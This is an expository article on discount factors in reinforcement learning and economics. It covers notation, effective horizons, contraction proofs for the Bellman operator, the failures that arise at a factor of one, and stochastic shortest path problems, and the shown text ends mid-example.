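# Discount factors of zero, one and in between in reinforcement learning and dynamic economics

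## What a discount factor is and how the two fields write it

A discount factor is a number, normally between 0 and 1, by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% as much as the same reward now, and a reward ten steps away counts for about 35%. Only the immediate reward counts if the factor is 0, while all rewards count equally regardless of delay if it is 1.

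In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers in the field usually write the discount factor as γ (gamma). Dynamic economics studies choices whose effects spread over time, such as how much income to save or when to accept a job, and economists usually write the factor as β (beta). The two fields share much of their mathematics, including dynamic programming, which splits a long decision problem into a choice for the present and a value for everything that follows. Standard theory in both fields takes the factor to be strictly between 0 and 1.

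### States, actions, rewards and values

A delivery robot in an office building can serve as an example. Its state is everything that bears on its next decision, such as its location, load and remaining charge. In each state it takes an action, such as turning left at a corridor. It then receives a reward, a single number that the designer chose as a measure of success, and moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. One decision and its reward make up a step. If the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of earlier history, the problem is a Markov decision process.

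A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The return is a single score for a stream of rewards, which makes it possible to compare policies. It is the sum of the rewards from a given step on, each multiplied by the discount factor once per step of delay. Because chance affects the rewards, a policy's value function gives the expected, or average, return from each state.

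The return has a property on which nearly all the theory rests. Write G_t for the return from step t, and R_{t+1} for the reward that follows the action at step t. Taking γ outside every term but the first gives

G_t = R_{t+1} + γ(R_{t+2} + γR_{t+3} + …) = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}

So the return now equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step. The same relation holds for expected returns, and for the best possible policy it becomes the Bellman equation:

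V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the optimal value of state s, r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in that state, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. V appears on both sides of the equation. One way to find it is to put a guess into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. The map from one guess to the next is the Bellman operator. When rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, this operator is a contraction, so the guesses converge to a single solution.

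The equation is even easier to solve when the problem has a last step, because the solver can start there and work backwards. *Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024) introduces the method with an unemployed worker who lives for two periods. The worker can accept today's wage offer and earn it in both periods, or refuse it, receive unemployment compensation this period, and draw a new offer next period. Suppose today's offer is 20, the compensation is 10, and the next offer is equally likely to be 20 or 50. In the last period the worker would accept either offer, since both exceed 10, so the expected wage is 35. Accepting today is worth 20 + 20β and refusing is worth 10 + 35β, so refusing is better when β exceeds 2/3. At β = 0 the worker accepts the 20, because next period's wage carries no weight.

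### One sum, two notations

A reinforcement learning paper typically writes the return as

G_t = Σ γ^k R_{t+k+1}, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

and an economics paper writes lifetime utility, from date 0, as

U = Σ β^t u(c_t), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

usually with an expectation in front when the future is uncertain. The change of letter is harmless. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a recent textbook, calls γ the discount factor, and that is also what economists call β. The other differences need more care.

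One difference between the formulas is timing. In the reinforcement learning formula, the first reward has the index t+1 because it arrives with the next state, after the action. In the economic formula, consumption c_t has the index of the period in which it is chosen. De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* that well-known reinforcement learning papers also differ, with some starting the return at R_{t+1} and others at R_t. As long as steps have a fixed length, the choice makes no difference, because every version gives the first reward the weight γ^0 = 1 and starts discounting with the second.

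The convention starts to matter when an agent acts in real time and its steps vary in length. For this case, De Asis and Sutton propose discounting the first reward too, by γ^Δ for a step of length Δ. If all steps have the same length, this multiplies every return by the same number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change unless γ = 0, an exception they note. Every return is then zero, because even the immediate reward is multiplied by zero. A zero discount factor therefore has its usual meaning, that only the immediate reward counts, only if the first reward is left undiscounted.

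The two fields also sum different quantities. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards directly. Economists normally start from consumption, c_t, and pass it through a utility function u, which measures how well off the person is in that period. Utility functions usually flatten out, so an extra unit of consumption adds less utility for someone who already consumes a lot. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, credit the economist Irving Fisher with making clear that a preference for consuming now can come from this flattening as well as from time preference proper. Someone with logarithmic utility who consumes 1 unit this year and 2 next year values a small addition next year half as much as the same addition now, even with β = 1. In economics, a discount factor of 1 therefore puts equal weight on utility at different dates, but does not make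 a person indifferent to when money arrives.

Firms are a partial exception, because the formula is the same but the discount factor comes from the market interest rate. In Sargent and Stachurski's example of a manager who sets prices and inventories, the sum is of profits, which are discounted by a factor of 1/(1+r) per period, where r is the interest rate.

The most common confusion is between a discount factor and a discount rate. Frederick and colleagues present the discounted-utility model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, with weights of (1/(1+ρ))^k on utility k periods ahead. They call ρ (rho) the discount rate, so the discount factor is 1/(1+ρ). The higher the rate, the lower the factor. A rate of 5% gives a factor of about 0.952, and a factor of 0.99 corresponds to a rate of about 1.01%. When economists speak of "zero discounting", they mean a rate of zero, which is a discount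 *factor of one*. A factor of zero would need an infinite rate. Some reinforcement learning texts also call the discount factor γ the discount rate.

### When β is not the discount factor

Some economists use β differently, in models of present bias, a tendency to favour today over all later dates. These "β-δ" models weight successive utilities by 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The long-run discount factor is δ (delta), and β is a one-off reduction applied to all later utilities. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied this form of discounting to individual consumers.

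With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the weights are 1, 0.665, 0.632 and 0.600. They drop by a third between today and tomorrow, then by 5% a step. A person with these weights prefers 10 now to 14 one step later (14 × 0.665 is 9.3), but prefers 14 in two steps to 10 in one. The second preference reverses when the nearer date arrives, so Laibson's consumers have a reason to restrict their future choices. Setting β = 1 in such a model removes the present bias and leaves ordinary discounting at δ. A reader who mistook this β for the usual discount factor would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped discounting.

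### Effective horizon and the length of a step

Suppose every step gives a reward of 1, forever. The return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ) for any γ below 1. This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is a rough count of the steps over which rewards still matter. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99, and 1,000 at 0.999, so the same increase in γ lengthens the horizon more when γ is closer to 1. *Gamma-Nets* (2019), which presents a neural network that predicts values for many discount factors at once, lists about 60 steps for 0.983 and 100 for 0.99.

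Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37, and the steps after it hold about 37% of the total weight. A large enough reward at one of those steps can determine which choice is best.

The meaning of a discount factor also depends on how long a step lasts. If a long step contains n short ones, the factor for the long step is the short-step factor raised to the power n. A factor of 0.99 per quarter is therefore 0.99⁴, or about 0.961, per year, and its effective horizon of 100 quarters is 25 years. For a program that acts 60 times a second, the same factor gives a horizon of 100 steps, which is less than two seconds. A factor of 0.99 is common in reinforcement learning. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a large experimental comparison of design choices, recommends starting with 0.99 and tuning γ for each environment,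 because performance depends heavily on it.

A per-second discount factor can also be converted to a per-step one. De Asis and Sutton use a factor of 0.5 per second in some of their tests, which is about 0.98 per step for a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019) gives its system's horizon in seconds, calculated as the length of a step divided by 1−γ. With steps of 0.133 seconds and a γ of 0.9993, the horizon was roughly three minutes of play. With a γ of 0.99, it would have been about 13 seconds.

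Researchers who vary the step length must choose what to hold constant. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated engine with intervals between decisions, Δt, of 0.25 to 8 units of simulated time. They held the horizon at 10 time units by setting γ = 1 − Δt/10, and found that this trained better than a single γ for all intervals. Their formula gives γ = 0.975 at the shortest interval and 0.2 at the longest. Since 32 short intervals fit into the long one, the alternative is to raise 0.975 to the 32nd power, which gives about 0.44. This power rule preserves the weight of a reward at a given delay, whereas their formula preserves the sum of the weights multiplied by the interval. The two rules nearly agree only when steps are short.

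Rewards may need converting as well. If a task gives reward at a steady rate per second, halving the step should halve the reward per step, or the return will roughly double even though the task is the same. In *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization*, Tallec and colleagues (2019) scaled rewards by the step length in one version of their baseline method. In the other, they adjusted only the discount factor, so that shorter steps would not make the learner short-sighted.

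### Two loops

The discount factor can determine which policy is best. In an example adapted from one Sridhar Mahadevan published in 1996, a robot chooses between two round trips from its home base. The short loop takes 5 steps and gives a reward of 5 on the last step. The long loop takes 10 steps and gives a reward of 20 on the last step. The other steps give no reward, and the robot chooses again every time it returns to base, forever.

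Let S be the value, at the base, of always taking the short loop. The first step has weight 1, so the fifth has weight γ⁴. After five steps the robot is back where it started with the same future ahead of it, now discounted by γ⁵. Hence S = 5γ⁴ + γ⁵S, and the same reasoning gives the value L of always taking the long loop:

S = 5γ⁴/(1−γ⁵)

L = 20γ⁹/(1−γ¹⁰)

Since 1−γ¹⁰ = (1−γ⁵)(1+γ⁵), setting S = L and cancelling the common terms gives 1 + γ⁵ = 4γ⁵ for γ strictly between 0 and 1. So γ⁵ = 1/3, and γ is about 0.803. The short loop is better below this value, and the long loop is better above it.

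| Discount factor γ | Value of short loop | Value of long loop | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.04 | short |
| about 0.803 | 3.11 | 3.11 | tie |
| 0.9 | 8.01 | 11.90 | long |
| 0.99 | 98.0 | 191.1 | long |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | the sums cannot tell |

The effective horizon at the crossover is about 5 steps, half the length of the long loop, yet the reward of 20 at step 10 is large enough to make the two loops equal in value. The crossover also depends on the step length. If the robot made decisions twice as often, the loops would last 10 and 20 steps and their values would cross at γ¹⁰ = 1/3, or γ of about 0.896, even though the building and the errands were the same.

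At γ = 0 the loops tie at the base because neither gives a reward on its first step, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. The long loop averages a reward of 2 per step and the short loop averages 1, but at γ = 1 both totals grow without limit, so comparing them doesn't show that the long loop is better.

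## Why the contraction argument needs a discount factor below one

In the two-loop example, the values were finite for every γ below 1 and infinite at 1. The standard theory also stops applying at 1. It relies on a theorem about repeated maps that Stefan Banach published in 1922. A discount factor below 1 guarantees that the Bellman operator meets the theorem's main condition, but a factor of 1 does not.

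### Banach's theorem

Let X be a complete metric space and T a map from X to itself. Suppose there is a number λ below 1 such that, for every pair of points x and y,

d(Tx, Ty) ≤ λ d(x, y)

Then T has exactly one fixed point x*, and repeated application of T from any starting point x_0 gives points x_k with

d(x_k, x*) ≤ λ^k d(x_0, x*)

A metric space is a set with a distance d between its points. It is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the set. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) illustrates the theorem with the map T(x) = x/2 + 1 on the real line. Starting from 0, repeatedly applying T gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and each step halves the distance to the fixed point, 2.

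Each application of T multiplies the distance between consecutive points by at most λ, so the distances from the k-th point onwards add up to at most λ^k/(1−λ) times the first distance. The sequence is therefore Cauchy, so it converges because the space is complete, and T leaves the limit unchanged. T cannot have a second fixed point, because it would have to shrink the distance between the two while leaving both where they are.

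The theorem can fail if the set is missing a limit point or if no single factor λ below 1 works for every pair of points. Halving is a contraction on the numbers greater than 0 and up to 1, but its only possible fixed point, 0, is not in the set. On the numbers from 1 upwards, the map x + 1/x brings every pair of points closer together, but the ratio of the new distance to the old approaches 1 as the points grow, and the map has no fixed point.

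### The Bellman operator shrinks every gap by γ

For the Bellman operator, the points are guesses at the value function. The distance between two guesses V and W is the largest gap between them at any state:

‖V − W‖ = max over s of |V(s) − W(s)|

Bounded guesses with this distance form a complete space. If rewards are bounded, the operator turns each bounded guess into another bounded guess. Problems with finitely many states and actions always have bounded rewards.

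The proof uses one inequality about maxima. For any two functions f and g of the action,

|max f − max g| ≤ max |f − g|

The maxima of two functions f and g differ by at most the largest gap between f and g at any single action. Let a be an action that maximizes f. Since max g is at least g(a), max f − max g is at most f(a) − g(a). Swapping f and g bounds max g − max f in the same way. In Rawat's example, two actions have values 3 and 5 under f, and 4.5 and 4 under g. The maxima differ by 0.5, while the largest gap at a single action is 1.5.

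Now apply the Bellman operator T to both guesses and compare the results at a state s:

|TV(s) − TW(s)|

= |max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)] − max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) W(s′)]|

≤ max over a of |γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) W(s′)| (by the inequality for maxima; the rewards cancel)

= **γ** · max over a of |Σ p(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − W(s′)]| (**γ comes out in front: the only line that shrinks the gap**)

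≤ γ · max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) |V(s′) − W(s′)|

≤ γ ‖V − W‖ (the probabilities sum to 1, and an average cannot exceed its largest term)

This holds at every state, so ‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖. If two guesses differ by at most 10 and γ is 0.9, the updated guesses differ by at most 9. Choosing the best action and averaging over next states can't widen the gap, but they may leave it unchanged.

### Blackwell's route

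Economics textbooks usually reach the same result through two conditions that David Blackwell published in 1965, which are often easier to check than the contraction inequality itself. Stachurski and Zhang (2020), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, give them in this form:

- Monotonicity: if V ≤ W at every state, then TV ≤ TW at every state.
- Discounting: for some b strictly between 0 and 1, T(V + c) ≤ TV + bc for every constant c ≥ 0.

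The Bellman operator satisfies both conditions when its discount factor is below 1. Raising the guess never lowers the value of any action, so it can't lower the maximum. Because the probabilities sum to 1, adding c to the guess at every state adds γc to the value of every action, and therefore to the maximum. For γ between 0 and 1, b can be γ. At γ = 0, the guess has no effect on the output, so any b works.

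Monotonicity and discounting together make T a contraction. If c = ‖V − W‖ is the largest gap between V and W, then V ≤ W + c. Monotonicity then gives TV ≤ T(W + c), and discounting gives T(W + c) ≤ TW + bc. Exchanging V and W gives TW ≤ TV + bc, so TV and TW differ by at most b times the gap between V and W.

Sargent and Stachurski prove the contraction directly for a job-search problem with no last period. A worker who accepts a wage w keeps it forever, which is worth w/(1−β). This amount doesn't depend on the guess of the value function, so changing the guess affects only the value of waiting, and the operator shrinks the gap between two guesses to at most β times its original size. At β = 1 the proof fails before it reaches the contraction inequality, because w/(1−β) is infinite for any positive wage.

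### What the theorem delivers

With γ below 1, the Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution, V*. Value iteration, which applies the Bellman operator repeatedly, converges to V* from any bounded starting guess. After k iterations, the error is at most γ^k times the initial error.

The proof must still show that V* is the best achievable return, which Rawat does by unrolling the equation. For any policy, V* is at least the expected discounted reward over the next n steps, plus γ^n times the expected value of V* at the state reached. The last term vanishes as n grows, because V* is bounded and γ is below 1. So no policy can do better than V*, and a policy that always takes an action attaining the maximum achieves it. This argument uses γ < 1 a second time, separately from the contraction.

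The contraction also gives an error bound that a program can compute without knowing V*. The distance from V to V* is at most the distance from V to TV plus the distance from TV to V*, and the second of these is at most γ‖V − V*‖. Rearranging gives

‖V − V*‖ ≤ ‖TV − V‖ / (1−γ)

The Bellman error, ‖TV − V‖, is how much one more iteration would change the guess. When γ is near 1, the error in value can be much larger than the Bellman error. In a savings model with a discount factor of β = 0.98, Sargent and Stachurski stop value iteration once the guess changes by no more than 0.00001, which guarantees a value error of at most 50 times that, or 0.0005. With β = 0.999, the multiple would be 1,000.

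The last bound concerns behaviour. Suppose a guess V is wrong by at most ε at any state, and a policy π is greedy for V, meaning that it takes whichever action looks best according to V. Write T_π for the operator that follows π instead of maximising, and V_π for the value of π. Because π is greedy, T_π V = TV. Hence

‖V* − V_π‖ ≤ ‖TV* − TV‖ + ‖T_π V − T_π V_π‖ ≤ γε + γ‖V − V_π‖ ≤ 2γε + γ‖V* − V_π‖

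and moving the last term to the left gives

‖V* − V_π‖ ≤ 2γε / (1−γ)

At γ = 0 the loss is zero however bad the guess is, because the best immediate reward doesn't depend on the guess. At γ = 0.99 the loss can reach 198ε, as a small example shows. A robot can stay where it is and receive a reward of −1.98 per step, or move to a second place and receive 0 for the move and every later step. Moving is optimal, and both places have a true value of 0. Suppose the guess is 1 for the first place and −1 for the second, so ε = 1. Staying then has an estimated value of −1.98 + 0.99 = −0.99, which ties with the estimated value of moving. If the robot breaks the tie by staying, it stays forever, and its total discounted reward is −198 instead of 0.

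### The cost of a factor near one

Each iteration multiplies the error by at most γ, so cutting the error a thousandfold takes at most ln(1000)/ln(1/γ) iterations, rounded up. At γ = 0, a single iteration gives the exact answer.

| Discount factor γ | Iterations that guarantee a thousandfold cut | Average iterations to an error below 0.001 in Rawat's test | Largest greedy loss, as a multiple of ε |
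|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | not tested | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 81 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 1,075 | 198 |
| 0.999 | 6,905 | 13,097 | 1,998 |

Rawat ran the test on random 50-state problems with a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and 1, starting from value estimates of zero. The iteration counts grow faster than the guarantee because the target error was fixed, while the values, and so the initial error, grow with γ.

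Iteration can produce a good policy long before it produces accurate values. In another of Rawat's examples, an owner must decide whether to keep or replace an engine that is either good or worn, with γ = 0.9. From the second iteration on, the maximising actions are the optimal ones, which are to keep a good engine and replace a worn one, but the value error takes 59 iterations to fall below 0.01.

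Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960, takes advantage of this. It computes the exact value of the current policy, switches to the greedy policy for that value, and repeats. Rawat says it usually takes 5 to 10 rounds regardless of γ, and in Sargent and Stachurski's savings model it was about ten times as fast as value iteration. Each round solves the linear equations (I − γP)V = r, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, r is the vector of its expected rewards, and I is the identity matrix. Fathi and Lee (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning*, point out that discounting guarantees that I − γP has an inverse, equal to the sum I + γP + γ²P² + … So policy iteration avoids much of the extra computation caused by a factor near 1, but in this form it still needs the factor to be below 1.

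### Three problems with a factor of one

At γ = 1, the proof above gives only ‖TV − TW‖ ≤ ‖V − W‖. The operator is then nonexpansive, which means it never moves two guesses further apart but need not bring them closer. Three small problems show what can go wrong.

A single state that returns to itself with a reward of 1 per step has the Bellman equation V = 1 + γV. For γ below 1, the solution is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). At γ = 1 the equation becomes V = 1 + V, which no finite number satisfies. Each iteration then adds 1 to the guess, so the guesses never converge.

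If the reward in that state is 0 instead, the equation at γ = 1 is V = V. Every real number solves it, as *Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates* (2026) notes in the same example. The true total reward is 0, but value iteration started at 5 stays at 5. The unrolling argument also fails here, because the final term is 5 at every n instead of going to 0.

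Suppose there are two states, A and B, with zero reward, and each always leads to the other. At γ = 1 the equations are V(A) = V(B) and V(B) = V(A), so any pair of equal numbers is a solution. But value iteration started at (1, 0) alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0) and never converges.

| Problem | Guesses at γ = 0.9 | Guesses at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One state, reward 1 | 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71, … towards 10 | 0, 1, 2, 3, … without limit |
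| One state, reward 0 | 5, 4.5, 4.05, … towards 0 | 5, 5, 5, … |
| Two states that swap, reward 0 | (1, 0), (0, 0.9), (0.81, 0), … towards (0, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), … |

*Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) uses maps of the plane to show what can happen without a contraction. A translation has no fixed point, and a reflection across a line has infinitely many. Adding 1 is a translation of the number line, and swapping two coordinates is a reflection across the diagonal.

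### The constant that never fades

All three problems have a common source, which is visible in Blackwell's discounting condition. Adding a constant c to the guess adds γc to the output. At γ = 1 it adds the whole of c:

T(V + c) = TV + c

At γ = 1, the guesses V and V + c stay c apart however often the operator acts on them. This is true of any Markov decision process when guesses can take any value at every state, so the operator is never a contraction on that space.

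For a fixed policy, the value equations at γ = 1 are (I − P)V = r, and the matrix I − P is singular, meaning that it has no inverse. Each row of P sums to 1, so multiplying I − P by a vector of equal numbers gives zero. The equations therefore have either no solution or infinitely many, depending on r. For example, if states A and B always lead to each other, the equations are V(A) − V(B) = r(A) and V(B) − V(A) = r(B). Adding them gives 0 = r(A) + r(B). If the rewards don't cancel, there is no solution. If they do, adding the same constant to both values of a solution gives another solution.

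The oscillation also requires a cycle of fixed length. After two steps each state returns to itself with no reward, so over two steps the swap behaves like two separate copies of the one-state problem with reward 0. A constant added to the guess for A alone passes to B on one update and returns to A on the next, unchanged in size. The guesses 1 and 0 therefore switch states at every update and never mix. If each state sometimes led back to itself, the two guesses would mix and converge.

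The result for the swap extends to problems with many states and actions. Zurek and Chen (2025) observe in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* that at γ = 1 the Bellman operator has no fixed point unless the best long-run average reward per step is zero. The two-loop robot can average 2 per step, so its Bellman equation has no finite solution. Average-reward methods start by subtracting the average reward from the operator's output, which restores a fixed point.

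### Convergence without a contraction

These failures show that γ = 1 removes the guarantee, but not that it rules out convergence. Banach's condition is sufficient, not necessary. Sargent and Stachurski give an economic example, the Solow–Swan growth model, in which next year's capital per worker is

g(k) = sAk^α + (1−δ)k

Here s is the saving rate, A is productivity, α is a number between 0 and 1, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Near k = 0, g is so steep that it moves nearby points further apart, so it is not a contraction. Yet from any positive starting point, capital moves steadily towards the same positive level. *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a dynamic programming problem can still have a unique solution at γ = 1 if every policy is guaranteed to reach a terminal state eventually.

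Even the swap can converge under a slightly different iteration. Moving only halfway from the current guess towards the operator's output takes (1, 0) to (½, ½), which is a fixed point. Lee and Ryu (2023), in *Accelerating Value Iteration with Anchoring*, studied another change, which pulls every new guess back towards the starting guess V_0. At γ = 1 their rule is

V_k = V_0/(k+1) + [k/(k+1)] TV_{k−1}

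On the swap, starting from (1, 0), it gives (½, ½), (⅔, ⅓), (½, ½), (0.6, 0.4) and so on. The guesses approach (½, ½).

Lee and Ryu proved that, for γ = 1, the method's guesses converge to a fixed point whenever one exists and the first iteration does not lower the starting guess at any state. After k iterations, the Bellman error is at most 1/(k+1) times the distance from the starting guess to a fixed point above it. A starting guess of zero meets the second condition if no reward is negative. They also constructed problems on which no method in a broad class, which includes ordinary value iteration, can guarantee a faster rate while the number of iterations is small relative to the number of states. The start (1, 0) in the swap doesn't meet the second condition, because the first iteration lowers the guess for A, but the method still converges.

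This result provides only part of what discounting does. It assumes that a fixed point exists, so it doesn't help with the state that gives a reward of 1 forever. It also doesn't select the right fixed point. For example, (½, ½) solves the swap's equations, although the true total reward is 0.

Anchoring also helps when γ is below 1, but it mainly reduces the Bellman error. For a fixed policy at γ = 0.999, Lee and Ryu's bounds on the Bellman error after 1,000 iterations are about 0.0022 times the initial value error with anchoring and 0.74 times without it. Dividing 0.0022 by 1−γ, as in the computable bound above, only limits the remaining value error to 2.2 times its initial size, so the small Bellman error alone doesn't guarantee that the values have improved. Lee and Ryu's direct bound on the value error is also about 2.2 times the initial error, roughly six times the 0.37 that ordinary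 value iteration guarantees.

Another approach is to compute the values only up to an additive constant. Suppose there are two states, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and each step has a ¾ chance of staying and a ¼ chance of switching. At γ = 1, starting from zero, the guesses for the two values are (1, 0), (1.75, 0.25), (2.375, 0.625) and so on. Both numbers grow without limit, but the difference between them goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches 2. A greedy policy depends only on such differences, because adding the same constant to every value doesn't change which action is best. *Smoothed analysis* uses this property for two-player games. It treats guesses that differ by a constant as the same point, so iteration can approximate the relative values of positions even when the average payoff is unknown.

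Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, applied this idea in a single analysis for every γ above 0 and up to 1. They measure error by its span, the largest entry minus the smallest, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every entry. Their theorem covers problems with n states and a unique optimal policy, under which the process eventually settles into a single group of states, with no fixed cycle length. Every n² iterations multiply the span of the error by at most γ^(n²) · ι, where ι (iota) is a number below 1 that depends on the problem. At γ = 1 this factor is ι, so the span still shrinks geometrically. The theorem doesn't cover the swap, because the swap has a fixed cycle, and the span of (1, 0) stays at 1 at every iteration.

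This seems to conflict with a 2025 result by Lee and Ryu that no method of the same class can guarantee better than a 1/(k+1) rate for average rewards. Mustafin and colleagues explain that the two results measure different quantities at different stages of the iteration. Lee and Ryu's bound uses the largest Bellman error at any state and applies to at most n−2 iterations. In their worst case, information needs n−1 steps to travel from one end of a chain of states to the other, so the early iterations can't reflect information from the far end, and the geometric rate appears only later.

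The theorem of Mustafin and colleagues does not cover problems in which the agent can get trapped in a region with a lower average reward than it could have earned elsewhere. Zurek and Chen's analysis includes these problems. Their bounds depend on the longest expected time that any policy can spend taking actions that reduce the best average reward the agent can still achieve. When the best average is the same from every state, that time is zero, and the agent no longer faces the difficulty of choosing the right region.

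## Conditions that can replace a discount factor below one

The convergence proof requires the influence of the distant future to shrink, but the shrinkage doesn't have to come from the discount factor or occur at every step. It can occur at γ = 1 if the task is sure to end, and it occurs in some economic models whose discount factor is sometimes above 1. A discount factor below 1 may not be enough if rewards grow faster than the factor shrinks them.

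### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Take any task with a discount factor of γ, and compare it with a second version that has no discounting but may stop at random. After each reward, the second version continues with probability γ and stops for good with probability 1−γ, independently of everything else. The first reward always arrives. The reward k steps later arrives only if the task has continued k times in a row, which has probability γ^k. Adding up the expected rewards gives

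expected total with random stopping = Σ γ^k E[R_{k+1}] = expected discounted return, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Every policy therefore has the same value in both versions. At γ = 0 the second version always stops after one reward, and at γ = 1 it never stops. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the expected number of rewards before it stops.

The Bellman equation leads to the same conclusion. We can add a terminal state with a value of 0, multiply every original transition probability by γ, and send the remaining probability, 1−γ, to the terminal state. The undiscounted equation for the new problem then contains Σ [γ p(s′ | s, a)] V(s′), which is the discounted sum from the original equation.

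Discounting and random stopping give the same return only in expectation. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, the discounted return is always 10. With random stopping, the total averages 10 but has a standard deviation of about 9.5, and one run in ten ends after a single reward. A risk-averse agent would therefore not treat the two as equivalent.

The chance of stopping can also depend on what the agent does. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) give each state and action a continuation probability α, and multiply both the reward and the discount factor by α. They applied this to a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, where α decreases when the body exceeds limits on quantities such as joint torque. The body need not fall over, because the stopping is only used to calculate value.

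With this scheme, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best, because policies that are likely to continue longer receive the constant more often. Under ordinary discounting, an extra c per step adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. Milosevic and colleagues add a constant to the reward as an incentive to stay within the limits.

### Tasks that are sure to end

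A stochastic shortest path problem is an undiscounted problem with a terminal state that gives no reward and that the process never leaves. The name comes from finding the shortest route to a destination when chance affects where each move leads, with the length of each move counted as a negative reward. A policy is proper if it is sure to reach the terminal state eventually from every starting state. Random stopping with a fixed probability is a special case in which every policy is proper.

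When γ = 1, a constant added to the value estimate at every state persists through each update. A terminal state rules out such a constant because its own value is known to be 0. If the estimates at all other states rise by c, the next update omits the share of c that the terminal state would have contributed.

The largest gap between two guesses may take several updates to shrink. Suppose state 2 always leads to state 1, which always leads to the exit. If two guesses differ by 1 at both states, their updates agree at state 1 but still differ by 1 at state 2. The largest gap disappears only on the second update. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) gives the general rule. If the process has at least a probability q > 0 of ending within m steps, from any state and under any policy, then m applications of the Bellman operator multiply the largest gap by at most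 1−q. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis showed that such an m exists for any problem with finitely many states and actions in which all policies are proper.

Paul Tseng showed in 1990 that a different measure of distance makes the operator contract in a single step. Give each non-terminal state a positive weight τ(s), larger for states further from the end, and define

‖V − W‖_τ = max over s of |V(s) − W(s)| / τ(s)

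A gap far from the end now counts for less than an equal gap close to it. Suppose that for some λ below 1, every state s and every action a satisfy

Σ p(s′ | s, a) τ(s′) ≤ λ τ(s)

where the sum runs over non-terminal next states. Write D for the weighted distance between V and W, so that |V(s′) − W(s′)| is at most D τ(s′). Then

|TV(s) − TW(s)|

≤ max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) |V(s′) − W(s′)|

≤ D · max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) τ(s′)

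≤ λ D τ(s)

Dividing by τ(s) gives ‖TV − TW‖_τ ≤ λ‖V − W‖_τ. Banach's theorem applies again, with λ in the role of γ.

One suitable weight for state s is τ(s), the longest expected time to the end from s under any policy, which is finite when all policies are proper. Each step takes one unit of time, so after any action the expected remaining time is at most τ(s) − 1. That is at most (1 − 1/τ_max) τ(s), where τ_max is the largest weight, so λ can be 1 − 1/τ_max. In the two-state example the weights are 1 and 2, and λ is ½. With random stopping the weight is 1/(1−γ) at every state and λ is γ, so the ordinary contraction is a special case of the weighted one.

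*Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning* applies Tseng's result to problems such as packing a knapsack or planning a route. The solver adds one item or city at a time, so the states form layers and every action leads to a later layer. An invalid choice, such as overfilling the knapsack, leads to the terminal state with a large penalty, so every policy remains proper. The contraction factor is the largest ratio between the weights of consecutive layers.

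A small factor of this kind does not guarantee that the largest error at any state shrinks quickly. With ten layers whose weights halve from one to the next, λ is ½, but the largest weight is 512 times the smallest, so the weighted error can halve several times while the largest error stays the same.

For a single policy, let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between non-terminal states. If its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1, repeated multiplication by P shrinks any vector toward zero. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) explains that this condition holds for every proper policy and that the policy's operator is therefore a contraction under some measure of distance. The condition also ensures that I − P has an inverse, so the value equations have exactly one solution. In the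 two-state example, the spectral radius is 0 even though the row for state 2 sums to 1.

### When a policy can avoid the end

Many tasks have policies that never finish. Suppose a robot can leave a room at a cost of 1, or wait at a cost of c per step. The undiscounted Bellman equation is

V = max(−1, −c + V)

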